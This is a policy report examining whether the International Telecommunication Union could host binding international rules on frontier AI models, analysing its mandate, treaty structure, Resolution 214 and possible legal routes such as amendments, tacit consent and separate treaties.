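# The International Telecommunication Union as a potential host for binding AI rules

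## What is the ITU, and what would hosting binding AI rules involve?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and digital technology. Governments work through it to agree which services may use which radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Its members also write technical standards for networks, and its staff help poorer countries build them. By its own count, the ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, such as companies and universities. Almost every government already belongs to it and accepts some of its texts as law, but it is less clear how much either fact would help it host binding international rules on AI.

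The ITU is older than the UN. Its history page lists twenty states that founded it in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union, several of which, such as Bavaria and Hanover, no longer exist as states. Radio had a separate treaty until 1932, when delegates at two parallel conferences in Madrid combined the telegraph and radiotelegraph treaties. According to the ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Madrid, 1932)*, they defined the combined subject, "telecommunication", as telegraphic or telephonic "communication of signs, signals, writing, facsimiles and sounds of any kind". The present name took effect on 1 January 1934, according to the UN System Chief Executives Board's *International Telecommunication Union*, and the ITU became a UN specialised agency in 1947.

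Members have since extended the ITU's work to satellites and, with much more argument, to the internet. The ITU now counts AI as the latest addition. This seems to be a different kind of extension, since telephones and satellites carry messages, which is not the main function of an AI model.

### Who decides what

The Plenipotentiary Conference is the ITU's highest body and meets every four years. Under the ITU Constitution, each member state has one vote, unless it has fallen two years behind with its contributions. Delegates set general policy, the strategic plan and the financial limits. They elect the Secretary-General and the other senior officials, and they alone can amend the ITU's two founding treaties. Companies and other organisations that join as Sector Members attend as observers without a vote, as the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) explains.

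The most recent conference ended in Doha on 27 November 2026. Of the 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the formal record of what a conference adopts (CircleID, *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*). Members re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*).

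Between these conferences, a Council of 48 member states governs the ITU using powers delegated by the Plenipotentiary Conference. It deals mostly with planning and finances. At its spring 2026 session, for instance, it approved the operational plan for 2027 and endorsed a draft strategic plan for the Doha conference (ITU, 2026). The General Secretariat, led by the Secretary-General, coordinates the ITU's work and manages its finances. Its staff may not take instructions from any government and have no power to make rules for governments.

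Most of the technical work happens in three sectors, each with its own meetings and an office under an elected director:

- The Radiocommunication Sector deals with frequencies and orbits. Its World Radiocommunication Conference normally meets every three to four years and can revise the treaty on radio use. The Radiocommunication Bureau examines governments' frequency and satellite filings, and a part-time Radio Regulations Board of at most twelve elected members takes up the cases that the ordinary procedures cannot resolve.
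- The Telecommunication Standardization Sector writes standards for networks and equipment, largely in study groups where company engineers sit beside officials.
- The Telecommunication Development Sector gives technical help to developing countries. Its conferences may not produce Final Acts at all, so nothing they adopt can become a treaty.

Global Partners Digital's *International Telecommunication Union* notes that only governments vote at ITU conferences. Other members pay fees to take part. Sector Members, which include companies, also help adopt technical standards, so companies' influence is greatest over the ITU's non-binding texts. If AI rules worked the same way, a developer could help write a voluntary test for its own models but could not vote on a treaty that made the test compulsory.

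### Which ITU texts bind governments

| Text | Who adopts it | Does it bind governments? |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution and Convention, the two founding treaties | Plenipotentiary Conference | Yes, once a state ratifies or otherwise accepts them |
| Administrative Regulations, two further treaties: the Radio Regulations and the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs) | World Radiocommunication Conference for the first; World Conference on International Telecommunications for the second | Yes, in the version that the state has accepted |
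| Resolutions | Conferences and assemblies | No; they direct the ITU's own work |
| Recommendations, the ITU's technical standards | The radio and standardization sectors | No, unless a law or contract makes them compulsory |

If the treaties conflict, Article 4 of the ITU Constitution provides that the Constitution prevails over the Convention, and both prevail over the Administrative Regulations. Conference decisions must also conform to the Constitution and the Convention, so delegates at a radio conference could not adopt a rule on AI models that the Constitution did not allow.

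Article 40 of the Constitution, the highest-ranking of the ITU's treaties, requires international telecommunication services to give absolute priority to messages concerning safety of life and to exceptionally urgent messages from the World Health Organization about epidemics. The Convention adds working detail, such as the duties of ITU officials. Neither treaty changes often. According to the ITU's *Collection of the basic texts of the International Telecommunication Union* (2023), members adopted both in 1992, amended them at five conferences up to 2010, and did not amend them in 2014, 2018 or 2022. The Internet Society expected no changes in 2026 either.

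The obvious example in the Administrative Regulations is the frequency table in Article 5 of the Radio Regulations, which divides the spectrum among services such as broadcasting, aviation and mobile phones. A government that let its broadcasters drown out aircraft navigation in a band allocated to aviation would break a treaty. The 2024 edition of the ITU's *Radio Regulations* contains the 1995 text with later conferences' revisions. The ITRs are a much less detailed treaty that sets general principles for international services. Some states apply a 1988 version and others a 2012 one.

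ITU Resolutions are not law, although they look like it. In *Resolution 5 (Rev.WRC-23)* (2023), on how radio waves travel in the tropics, delegates instructed the Secretary-General to help developing countries with their measurements, but only invited governments to send in the results. Delegates could likewise pass a Resolution on AI that instructs the Secretary-General to open a register of AI models without obliging any government to put a model in it.

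Recommendations are by far the most numerous ITU texts, with more than 6,000 in force in its standardization sector. The ITU describes them as non-mandatory until states adopt them in national law. One of them, H.264, specifies a method of compressing video that phones and streaming services use worldwide, though no treaty forced manufacturers to adopt it. The ITU attributes the generally high compliance to the quality of the standards and to their role in letting networks connect with one another. The second reason does not apply well to AI safety, because a telephone operator that ignores the standards may be unable to connect to other networks, while an AI developer can skip a safety test without making its model run any worse.

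A Recommendation can also gain treaty force, depending on how a treaty refers to it. Under a resolution of the ITU's radio conferences, any text that the Radio Regulations incorporate by reference has the same treaty status as the Regulations. By contrast, governments explicitly stated in the 2012 ITRs that citing a standard does not give it the legal status of the treaty.

Even the binding texts bind states, not companies. Under Article 6 of the ITU Constitution, governments must obey the treaties in the stations they run themselves, and must "take the necessary steps to impose the observance" of the treaties on the operators they authorise. A telephone company answers to its national regulator, which is responsible for applying the treaty. AI rules at the ITU would presumably need the same arrangement. A government would accept the duty, and would then have to pass a domestic law, or use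 an existing one, that applied to the developer.

### A sample obligation, and the states it has to reach

The AI systems at issue here are frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. This excludes a program that only plays chess, however well. The frontier changes as developers release new leading models several times a year, while the ITU's radio conferences meet only every three to four years. A treaty that defined the frontier by a fixed number, such as the amount of computation used in training, could soon cover the wrong models.

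This report uses one example throughout, a treaty duty to notify and test. It would require each state to ensure that developers under its authority report any frontier model to a named body, and put it through agreed tests, before making it available to others.

This is a fairly modest rule. It bans nothing, so a developer could comply in full and still release a model that had done badly in the tests. It also doesn't cover a company that uses a powerful model only internally, because that model is never released. Even so, governments would have to agree on what counts as "frontier", which tests to run and who receives the notices.

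It also requires the right governments. A host state, in what follows, is one with legal authority over a frontier developer or over the computers that the developer uses. Today that chiefly means the United States and China. (The "host" in "host state" has nothing to do with the ITU acting as host to the rules.)

Broad membership matters for radio because every country has transmitters that can disrupt its neighbours' services, so each additional member closes a gap in the rules' coverage. Frontier AI models, by contrast, come from very few countries. The United States and China have only two of the ITU's 194 votes, but an agreement between them alone would cover most frontier models. If the other 192 members all accepted the sample obligation and these two did not, the treaty would have nearly universal membership, yet most of its parties would have nothing to notify.

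The remaining members still matter somewhat, because a developer might move to one of them or rent a data centre there, which would make that country a host state too. Members with large markets could also refuse models that had not gone through the tests. Their support could add to the host states' consent or put pressure on those states, but it is hard to see it replacing that consent.

### Five requirements

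For the ITU to carry the sample obligation as an enforceable rule, five things would have to be true.

1. The rule must fall within the ITU's mandate. The purposes in Article 1 of the Constitution concern telecommunications, and it is not obvious that testing an AI model is a telecommunications matter.
2. The host states must consent. ITU members can outvote a government at a conference, but a new treaty text does not bind a state that refuses it.
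3. States must disclose what developers are building. Governments already notify the ITU of radio frequencies they have assigned. A frontier model is a commercial secret and possibly a military asset, so the reasons to stay quiet are stronger.
4. Someone must be able to check. A foreign engineer with the right receiver can pick up an undeclared transmitter. An undeclared model on a company's own computers gives off no comparable signal.
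5. A breach must have a consequence. Under Article 39 of the Constitution, members undertake to inform and, as appropriate, assist one another when someone infringes the treaties, which is some way short of a penalty.

Mandate and consent determine whether an obligation exists. How far it changes a reluctant developer's behaviour depends on the other three, which also depend on one another. A penalty is of little use if nobody can detect the breach, and inspectors need a declaration to compare with what they find.

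### Three meanings of "host"

How much of this the ITU itself would have to supply depends on what "host" means, and the word covers three quite different jobs.

Making the rules is the most demanding part. Governments would negotiate the sample obligation at an ITU conference and adopt it as ITU treaty text, as they do with the Radio Regulations. The ITU's mandate would have to extend to AI models, and the host states, as ITU members, would have to accept the result.

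A second job is running a register or secretariat for rules that governments make elsewhere. The United States, China and a few others might agree on the obligation in their own treaty and ask ITU staff to receive the notices and keep the records. The Radiocommunication Bureau does something like this for radio with the Master International Frequency Register. The legal force would come from the outside treaty, so the 194 members would not need to agree on its substance. They would still have to let the staff do the work, and somebody would have to pay for it. Article 11 of the ITU Constitution offers a limited precedent. It allows the Secretary-General to act as depositary (the official keeper) of special arrangements between some of the members, but those arrangements concern telecommunications.

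The third job is convening talks. The ITU already does this for AI, most visibly at its AI for Good summits, and governments take on no obligations by attending. Talks can help governments prepare an agreement, whether at the ITU or elsewhere.

What members agreed about AI in Doha fits none of the three neatly, but is closest to the ordinary work of the standards and development sectors. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists priorities that include secure and interoperable use of AI, support for international AI standards, and help for developing countries in building skills, but not notifying or testing frontier models. The provisional Final Acts might contain more, but CircleID reported that only authorised ITU users can open them.

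## Does the ITU's mandate cover AI models?

The ITU's founding treaties give it authority over telecommunications, and training or testing an AI model is mostly not telecommunication. The treaties do cover the networks that carry a model's traffic, including networks operated by an AI system. Governments have used Resolutions to expand the ITU's work much further, but a Resolution cannot extend what the treaties cover.

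### What the Constitution covers

Article 1 of the ITU Constitution lists the organisation's purposes, almost all of which explicitly concern telecommunications. Members are to cooperate on the "rational use of telecommunications of all kinds", spread the benefits of new telecommunication technologies and help developing countries build networks. The ITU may also "make regulations", adopt resolutions and carry out studies, but only on "telecommunication matters".

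Two of the purposes look more promising for a government that wants AI rules, though both concern telecommunications. One is to promote measures for the safety of life "through the cooperation of telecommunication services", which suggests distress calls more than model testing. The other is to promote, by cooperating with other organisations, a "broader approach" to telecommunications in the global information economy and society.

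The annex to the ITU Constitution defines telecommunication as the "transmission, emission or reception" of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio, light or other electromagnetic means. "Intelligence" here has its older sense of news or information, so it doesn't help the case for covering AI. The definition is very broad about what people send and how they send it, but it lists only those three acts and does not mention storing information, calculating with it or making decisions.

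The treaties also limit which operators have to obey them. States must impose them on "operating agencies", meaning people, companies or public bodies that run telecommunication installations for international services, or installations capable of causing harmful interference. A telephone company fits this description, but an AI developer that buys its network connection like any other business probably doesn't.

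No court routinely checks whether an ITU conference has stayed within these limits. Article 56 leaves disputes over interpretation to negotiation, diplomacy or any other method the parties agree on, with arbitration if they use none of these. If every government, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier models were a telecommunication matter, probably no one would stop them. The text matters most when a government objects, because it gives that government a good legal reason to refuse.

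### How "ICT" entered the Resolutions but not the treaties

The amendment marks printed beside Article 1 show that members last changed it in 1998. The article does not contain the phrase "information and communication technology" (ICT), but Resolutions have used the phrase freely since then. By 2014, there were Resolutions on confidence and security in the use of ICT, on measuring ICT, and on the ITU's role in developing "telecommunications/information and communication technologies" (Final Acts, ITU, 2014). The slash lets delegates add computing to the ITU's work without specifying how much computing they mean.

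Some members considered putting ICT into the treaties as well. In 2009, a working group of the ITU Council offered a choice between defining ICT in the Constitution or Convention and leaving it out to stay flexible. Twenty governments in the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), a regional group, favored flexibility and proposed no change to either treaty. In APT's *Definition of ICT* (2010), they repeated their 2006 view that "telecommunication" already covered "all the network-related aspects" of ICT, a generous reading that still excludes the aspects unrelated to networks.

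The 2010 Plenipotentiary Conference asked for a working definition of "information and communication technology" for use outside the treaties. According to ITU's *Report on the work carried out by the Correspondence Group* (2014), 35 governments and other bodies in 26 countries proposed 28 definitions. In September 2013 the group settled on "technologies and equipment that handle" information and communication, with creating, collecting and storing as examples of handling. A data centre full of AI chips would easily fit this definition.

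However, the group attached conditions. It did not intend the definition to include content, services, software or applications, to appear in the Constitution or Convention, or to expand what the ITU does. An AI model is software, so these conditions exclude most of what the wording seemed to cover. Bulgaria, Lithuania, Portugal and Romania had insisted that software fell outside the definition. Japan, Canada and the United States wanted to keep the term out of legally binding texts. Brazil, the United States and the four European states also warned that taking part in the exercise did not mean agreeing to a wider role for the ITU.

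The ITU's own technical experts disliked the conditions placed on the definition. One study group chair had pointed out that the boundary between hardware and software was fading. In June 2014 all the chairs of the standardization study groups agreed that the definition was "not yet mature enough", according to an ITU conference document (2014). They were concerned only about the conditions and had no objection to the basic wording. Their complaint seems fair, since modern networks depend heavily on software.

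At the 2014 Plenipotentiary Conference in Busan, a committee agreed not to define ICT and passed the question to the next conference, according to the APT. In the ITU's (2014) list of proposals, the only entries for the annex of treaty definitions are requests for "no change" from the United States and the Asia-Pacific group.

Opinion had changed little by 2026. The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) asked for no change to any part of the Constitution or Convention, and argued that members could change policy more efficiently by revising Resolutions. In a proposal published by the ITU (2026), African states asked for the Convention to stay as it was because they considered it robust enough for "current and future challenges" in telecommunications and ICT. The outcomes the ITU announced from Doha include no treaty amendment. No attempt to write ICT into the Constitution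 seems to have succeeded.

Under international law, the way parties apply a treaty counts in interpreting it if it shows that they agree on its meaning. ITU members have adopted Resolutions on ICT for many years, so a supporter of AI rules could still argue that this practice has changed what the treaties mean. But several of those members said explicitly that they were not widening the ITU's role, and the drafters left software out of the definition, so it is hard to infer an agreement to regulate software.

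### A training run, an online model and a network agent

Training a model on thousands of chips in a single building falls outside the ITU's binding rules. The chips exchange data over copper and optical fibre, which on a very literal reading is telecommunication, as the definition sets no minimum distance. But the training itself consists of calculations that adjust the numbers inside the model, rather than transmissions. The developer also doesn't provide an international service, which under the annex must connect offices or stations that are in, or belong to, different countries. The Constitution also opens by recognising each state's sovereign right to regulate its own telecommunication.

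One ITU duty might apply to the data centre where a developer trains a model, but it concerns radio noise. In Article 45, members recognise that they need to take practicable steps to stop electrical equipment from causing harmful interference, which would apply equally to equipment in a steelworks. If the developer spread the training over data centres in two countries, the link between them would carry international traffic. ITU rules could then apply to the company operating the link, but not to what the model was learning.

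The ITU's mandate is harder to apply to a model that a developer sells abroad through an online interface. When a customer in Kenya types a question, a network carries it to a computer in the United States, the model computes an answer, and the network carries the answer back. Carrying the messages is plainly telecommunication, but computing the answer is not. This is a problem for proposals to use the ITU, because safety tests are about the computing.

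Article 4, under which the Administrative Regulations "regulate the use of telecommunications", gives weak support for ITU rules on AI models. A government in favour of such rules could argue that selling a model online is a use of telecommunications, so a treaty could set conditions for it. But the same argument would let the ITU write rules for banks and surgeons, because online banking and remote surgery use telecommunications too. The definitions also count against the argument, because an international telecommunication service offers a "telecommunication capability", whereas a model's developer sells answers and buys that capability from somebody else.

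An ITU rule could regulate models indirectly, by forbidding network operators to carry traffic to any model that had not undergone agreed tests. Such a rule would be about transmission and would apply to operating agencies, so it fits the text much better. But it would also make telephone and internet companies responsible for enforcing AI policy, and it would do little about a model that customers download once and run on their own machines.

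The text applies most to AI when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, controls a telecom network. The network's operator is an operating agency, and its duties are the same whether a person or a program makes the decisions. Under Article 38, members must ensure, so far as possible, that international channels are operated using the methods that experience has shown to work best. Distress messages keep their absolute priority even if an agent routes them.

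ITU members are already writing standards for AI. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) describes study groups working on collaborative AI agents, a way to benchmark generative AI in telecom networks, and methods for monitoring machine learning. Another group is working on security threats, trust and identity management for agents. The standards are voluntary, but their subject is well within the ITU's mandate.

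Even here, the ITU's reach depends on what the model does in the network. If a network operator used an agent built on a frontier model, an ITU treaty could plausibly require the operator to show that the agent would not drop emergency calls. It could less easily require the developer to test whether the same model could help someone make biological weapons, which has nothing to do with running a network. The sample obligation to notify and test applies to a frontier model however customers use it. On the present text, the ITU could adopt only the small part of that obligation that concerns telecommunications.

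### Cutting off a foreign AI service

Two other articles might interest a government that considered a foreign model dangerous. In Article 34 of the ITU Constitution, members reserve the right to cut off private telecommunications that "may appear dangerous to the security of the State", or that are contrary to its laws, public order or decency. A state that stops a private telegram must normally notify the office that sent it, but it need not give notice when it cuts off other private traffic.

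Article 35 is broader and lets a state suspend international service, either generally or only for certain connections or kinds of correspondence, whether outgoing, incoming or in transit. The state must immediately notify all other members through the Secretary-General, but it doesn't have to give a reason or wait for approval.

Neither article mentions AI, but the traffic between a customer and a foreign AI company looks like private telecommunication on any ordinary reading. A government could therefore cite Article 34 to block a model whose developer had refused to test it, as long as national law allowed the block. Article 35 includes outgoing traffic, so a state that hosts AI developers could also use it to cut off their customers abroad. Under Article 36, members accept no responsibility towards users of international services, particularly for damages.

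These articles are a weak way to enforce AI rules, though. They preserve a government's freedom to block a service but don't require it to do so. A block stops the connection, but the developer can go on training the model and selling it elsewhere. Users can often get around a block by sending their traffic through a third country. A country with a large market might still change a developer's mind by threatening a block, but the pressure would come from the size of the market. The ITU treaties would only help the government argue that it had broken no telecommunications obligation.

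### Resolution 214 and the attempts to rewrite it

The Plenipotentiary Conference adopted Resolution 214, on AI, in Bucharest in 2022. The resolution combined a proposal from the United States and Canada with one from CEPT, the European group of postal and telecommunications administrations, according to *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a CircleID commentary by Anthony Rutkowski of the firm Netmagic Associates. The title of CEPT's draft, *Artificial Intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), already tied AI to networks.

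In the adopted text, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), delegates resolved that the ITU should act "within its mandate and core competencies". They asked it to continue its work on AI related to telecommunications/ICTs and to foster the networks that AI needs. They instructed the Secretary-General to focus on networks that support AI and on AI that makes networks more efficient. They also noted that other bodies, including UNESCO and the OECD, were developing AI principles and standards within their own mandates. The resolution mentions "opportunities and challenges" but contains nothing about dangerous capabilities, testing frontier models or duties for developers.

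Later texts have similar limits. APT's *New Res (AI)*, a proposal led by China, called for standards work on AI safety and trustworthiness, but only "in telecommunications/ICTs". In 2025 the ITU's development conference adopted an Egyptian proposal on technical assistance and training. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* describes the result as a "binding recommendation", but it can't be binding in the way a treaty is, since development conferences cannot adopt treaties.

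In practice, ITU staff have taken on some work beyond networks. They had counted more than 100 AI activities by the end of 2025, according to the ITU report on Resolution 214. They launched a training course on AI governance in October 2025, and an academic advisory body is preparing a report that covers artificial general intelligence. The ITU also shares the secretariat of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, under a mandate from the UN General Assembly. Its website now calls it "The United Nations agency for digital technologies". In November 2026, the ITU announced that it had launched a pledge on AI's climate footprint with the presidency of the COP31 climate conference (ITU, 2026).

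None of this creates treaty duties for governments, but the United States proposed to stop some of it. Its draft was one of six proposals to revise Resolution 214 that governments sent to the Doha conference. The others came from the African Telecommunications Union, CEPT, Australia, the Arab States, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly. Rutkowski called these five proposals "modest". The ATU (2026) reported that the African group had made AI one of its 12 priority areas by April, along with subjects such as cybersecurity and the ITRs.

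According to a commentary on CircleID, the US draft would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. The commentary's title favours keeping the Resolution, so the draft's own wording may be less stark than this summary. The proposed ban does fit with broader US resistance to global AI governance.

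A ban of this kind would have limited the ITU's own work unless and until a later conference lifted it, though it would not have changed Article 1. The Constitution already makes it doubtful that the ITU could adopt the sample obligation as its own treaty text. The ban could also have ruled out less demanding jobs, such as keeping a register for AI rules that governments had agreed elsewhere, or convening talks about them.

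The change to "super intelligence" is harder to interpret. The term usually means AI far more capable than people, which excludes a program that balances the load on a mobile network. Read literally, the revised Resolution would no longer have covered most of the ITU's AI work. The drafters may have intended that, or they may only have wanted a new name for AI.

The Doha text is still restricted. The announced outcomes, which Gibson reproduces, refer to "AI technologies" rather than super intelligence and include no ban on governance work. This suggests the US draft did not pass in full, although a short announcement could easily leave out a restrictive clause. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reported that governments had agreed to expand the ITU's work on AI.

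The announced wording is close to that of 2022, with AI standards meant to make ICTs "more efficient, resilient". Unlike the 2022 text, it also promotes the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies" without limiting that use to telecommunications. If the adopted Resolution also omits this limit, ITU staff could cite it to justify some broader work on AI security.

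## By what legal routes could an ITU rule on AI become binding?

ITU members have five ways to make a rule on AI binding. They could amend the Constitution or the Convention, create a third set of Administrative Regulations, revise the ITRs, add provisions to the Radio Regulations, or negotiate a separate AI treaty that names the ITU as its secretariat or registrar. A host state determined to refuse the rule can do so under all five. The routes differ in how much a government must do to refuse and in whether they overcome the limits of the ITU's mandate.

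| Route | Who can start it | Majority | Whom it binds | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the Constitution or Convention | Any member state, at least eight months before a Plenipotentiary Conference | Two-thirds of accredited delegations for the Constitution, more than half for the Convention | States that ratify | Over a year after the vote, and the next regular vote is in 2030 |
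| Create a third set of Administrative Regulations | Any member state, as above | Two-thirds to amend the Constitution, then a vote on the regulations | States that ratify the amendment and accept the regulations | Two rounds, so probably well into the 2030s |
| Revise the ITRs | The Plenipotentiary Conference, by calling a WCIT | More than half of the delegations voting | States that consent, including signatories that stay silent for long enough | No fixed schedule; about eight years last time |
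| Add to the Radio Regulations | The ITU Council, which sets the agenda with members' agreement | More than half of the delegations voting | As for the ITRs | Several years to reach the agenda, then about a year |
| Write a separate AI treaty | Any group of states | Whatever they choose | States that join | Anything from months to never |

### Amending the founding treaties

Under Article 55 of the ITU Constitution, any member state can propose an amendment. The proposal must reach the Secretary-General at least eight months before the Plenipotentiary Conference opens, and the Secretary-General must publish it at least six months before. A government that misses the deadline can only suggest changes to another state's amendment, but it may do so at any time. For instance, if one country had proposed a new definition of telecommunication, another could ask the conference to add AI to it.

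An amendment to the Constitution needs the votes of two-thirds of the delegations that are accredited to the conference and have the right to vote. This is stricter than two-thirds of the votes cast, because abstaining or skipping the session has the same effect as voting no. If all 179 states that attended in Doha had the right to vote, an amendment there would have needed 120 votes. The Convention is easier to amend, because its Article 42 requires only more than half of those delegations, which would have been 90 votes. But the Convention ranks below the Constitution, so delegates could not use it to get around the limits in Article 1 of the Constitution.

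The United States and China could not block an amendment with their two votes, but neither would have to accept it. An amendment takes effect on a date the conference sets, and only among the states that have ratified it (formally accepted it) by then. A state that does nothing stays under the old text, in which AI models are still largely outside the ITU's mandate. A state also cannot ratify only part of a package of amendments, so if the 2030 conference adopted an AI clause along with a popular change to the budget rules, governments would have to ratify both or neither.

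Some governments take a very long time to ratify amendments to the ITU Constitution. Members adopted one set in Marrakesh on 18 October 2002, to take effect on 1 January 2004 among the states that had ratified by then. For Britain, these amendments took effect on 2 August 2017, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Instruments Amending the Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union* (2017). Britain ratified the 1998 amendments on the same day, according to UK Parliament's *Instruments Amending the Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union*, and a separate UK Parliament page gives that date for the 2010 amendments too. Britain remained an ITU member throughout. States that had signed the original 1992 Constitution lost their votes if they had not ratified it within two years of its taking effect, but Article 55 sets no such penalty for failing to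 ratify an amendment.

### When silence counts as consent

Under Article 4 of the Constitution, the Administrative Regulations are binding on all member states, but Article 54 determines which version binds each state. A revision takes effect on the date written into it, at first only for governments that have already told the Secretary-General that they accept it. They can do this by depositing an instrument of ratification or by sending a notice.

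Governments often sign a revision at the end of a conference and leave formal acceptance for later. For the time in between, Article 54 provides for "provisional application", which means that a state applies the new rules while it decides whether to accept them. When the revision takes effect, provisional application starts automatically for every state that signed, unless the state opposed it when signing. If a state still hasn't announced a decision 36 months after the revision took effect, Article 54 treats it as having consented, which lawyers call tacit consent.

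In ordinary ratification, which still applies to the Constitution itself, a government that never gets around to ratifying has no new duties. Under Article 54, a government that signs and then does nothing acquires them permanently after three years, even if its parliament never voted on them. Take a revision that enters into force on 1 January 2033:

- A government that notifies its acceptance in 2032 must comply from 1 January 2033.
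- A government that signs and says nothing must apply the revision provisionally from the same date. On 1 January 2036 it becomes fully bound.
- A government that signs, but notifies the Secretary-General in 2034 that it does not accept the revision, can stop applying it then.
- A government that signs but opposes provisional application at the time doesn't have to apply the revision unless it later consents.
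- A government that never signs and never consents has no duties under the revision.

The last two cases depend on interpretation. The 36-month clause covers a member state that fails to announce its decision "under No. 218", the paragraph on how provisional application ends. A state that never began provisional application has no such decision to announce, so the clause should not apply to it. The clause could be read to cover every member, but that is hard to reconcile with the rule that a revision takes effect only for states that have notified their consent.

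A state can also attach a reservation when it signs, and Article 54 preserves that reservation even if the state then stays silent. After the 36 months, a state has far fewer ways to avoid being bound. The Constitution has no procedure for withdrawing from a single revision. Article 57 lets a state leave on one year's notice, but only by renouncing both founding treaties at once.

Tacit consent is therefore more likely to bind governments that are slow to ratify than those that oppose the rules. An American administration that opposed AI rules would not sign. But if a sympathetic government signed and its legislature then stalled, the clause could make the duty permanent under international law without a domestic vote.

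### New regulations, or additions to the existing ones

Article 4 of the Constitution lists only two sets of Administrative Regulations. To add a third set for AI, members would have to amend that list, which requires the approval of two-thirds of accredited delegations. The sets have changed before, as the 1988 ITRs replaced separate telegraph and telephone regulations. A new set would let members keep detailed AI rules in a text that is easier to revise than the Constitution.

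Besides changing the list, members would have to widen the ITU's purposes, or the AI regulations could deal only with telecommunications. They would also have to choose a conference to revise them, since Articles 13 and 25 assign the two existing sets of regulations to the radio conference and the WCIT.

Another problem is that Article 54's rules on provisional application and tacit consent apply to a "revision" of the Administrative Regulations, and a completely new set may not count as one. Unless the drafters addressed this explicitly, a state that ratified the constitutional amendment might not be bound by the AI regulations until it separately accepted them.

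Member states can revise the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs) without amending the ITU Constitution, but a revision has to stay within the ITU's existing mandate. It could plausibly impose duties on network operators that use AI agents, but a general duty to test frontier models would fall outside that mandate.

WCITs also have no regular schedule. The 2006 Plenipotentiary Conference called for the WCIT that met in Dubai in December 2012, and the revised ITRs took effect on 1 January 2015. At the same pace, a call in late 2030 would produce a treaty in force in early 2039. The law does not require the process to take so long, but the 2012 meeting ended in a split that has made many governments wary of another WCIT. Before Doha, the Internet Society opposed a new WCIT, partly because it could lead to treaty-level rules on matters that the organisation would rather leave to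 technical bodies.

The Radio Regulations have the most reliable procedure for making rules binding. Governments last revised them in Dubai in December 2023 (SatNews, *World Radiocommunication Conference revises the ITU Radio Regulations to support spectrum sharing*, 2023), and most of the changes took effect on 1 January 2025.

An AI proposal would first have to get onto the agenda of a radio conference. Under the Convention, members should settle the agenda's general scope four to six years ahead, and the Council sets the final version, preferably two years ahead, with the agreement of a majority of member states. According to the amendments published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, states that do not reply to the Council's consultation are not counted. If no more than half of the members reply, the Council consults them again, and the second result stands regardless of how many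 reply.

The 2027 radio conference already has its agenda, so the one due in 2031 is a more realistic target. New provisions could then take effect around the start of 2033, and signatories that stayed silent would become fully bound around the start of 2036. The provisions would have to be about radio, but members could use them to regulate an AI system that chooses frequencies for a fleet of satellites, for example by requiring the operator to show that the system will not cause harmful interference.

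### A separate treaty with a job for the ITU

A separate treaty would avoid the mandate problem, at least for the rules themselves. Its negotiators could decide how many ratifications it needs to enter into force.

ITU members would still have to approve the ITU's part in it. The existing provision for special arrangements covers only telecommunications, and ITU staff cannot commit the organisation on their own. Minutes published by the ITU (2018) show that members restricted when the organisation may enter memoranda of understanding that the Secretary-General considers to have substantial financial or strategic implications.

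Supporters of this route can point to the Tampere Convention, a treaty that makes it easier to bring telecommunications equipment into a disaster area. Governments adopted it in Finland on 18 June 1998, outside the ITU's own treaty procedures. It commits its parties to reduce, where possible, the licensing and import rules that delay relief teams, but a country receiving help keeps control over what happens on its territory. The treaty took effect on 8 January 2005, after the required 30 states had accepted it.

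The ITU's role in the Tampere Convention is limited to technical help, even though the treaty's subject is well within its field. Article 2 makes the UN Emergency Relief Coordinator responsible for running the system and requires the Coordinator to seek the cooperation of other UN agencies, "particularly" the ITU. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary. An AI treaty could give the ITU a similar role, such as advising on the security of the channel through which governments send notices. Although its subject is rather uncontroversial, the Tampere Convention took more than six years to enter into force after it was adopted.

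The Space Protocol is a closer precedent, because governments invited the ITU to supervise a registry that a treaty made outside the ITU would create. The Protocol is one of several treaties under the 2001 Cape Town Convention, which helps lenders accept expensive movable equipment as security for a loan. If an airline stops paying, for example, the lender can enforce its claim on the aircraft. The Protocol would extend this to satellites and their parts. Lenders would record their claims in the international registry, and a claim registered earlier would rank ahead of one registered later.

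UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that drafts private-law treaties, oversaw the negotiations. Forty states took part in a conference in Berlin in 2012, where delegates invited the ITU to consider becoming the registry's Supervisory Authority. The ITU (2018) described this role in a report to the 2018 Plenipotentiary Conference. The Supervisory Authority would appoint and oversee a separate registrar, approve the registry's regulations and set its fees, which would cover the Authority's reasonable costs. The registrar would run the database and compensate anyone who suffered a loss because of an error. The ITU would not interpret the treaty or enforce it.

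This was a fairly light job. Another UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), had supervised the equivalent aircraft registry since March 2006. By early 2014 that registry had processed some 420,000 registrations without any compensation claims, and ICAO had not needed to hire extra staff, according to a UNIDROIT note in the same report.

ITU members still could not decide whether the ITU should become the supervisory authority for the future international registration system for space assets. In 2011 the Secretary-General urged the Council not to miss the opportunity. ITU's *Supervisory Authority of the future international registration system for Space Assets* recounts that members asked about cost, liability, legal immunity and whether the role fitted the ITU's purposes. The 2014 Plenipotentiary Conference told the Council to keep monitoring the matter. In 2015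 a majority of the Council members who spoke wanted the ITU to accept the role, but in 2016 several thought it was too early, partly because nobody had yet found a registrar.

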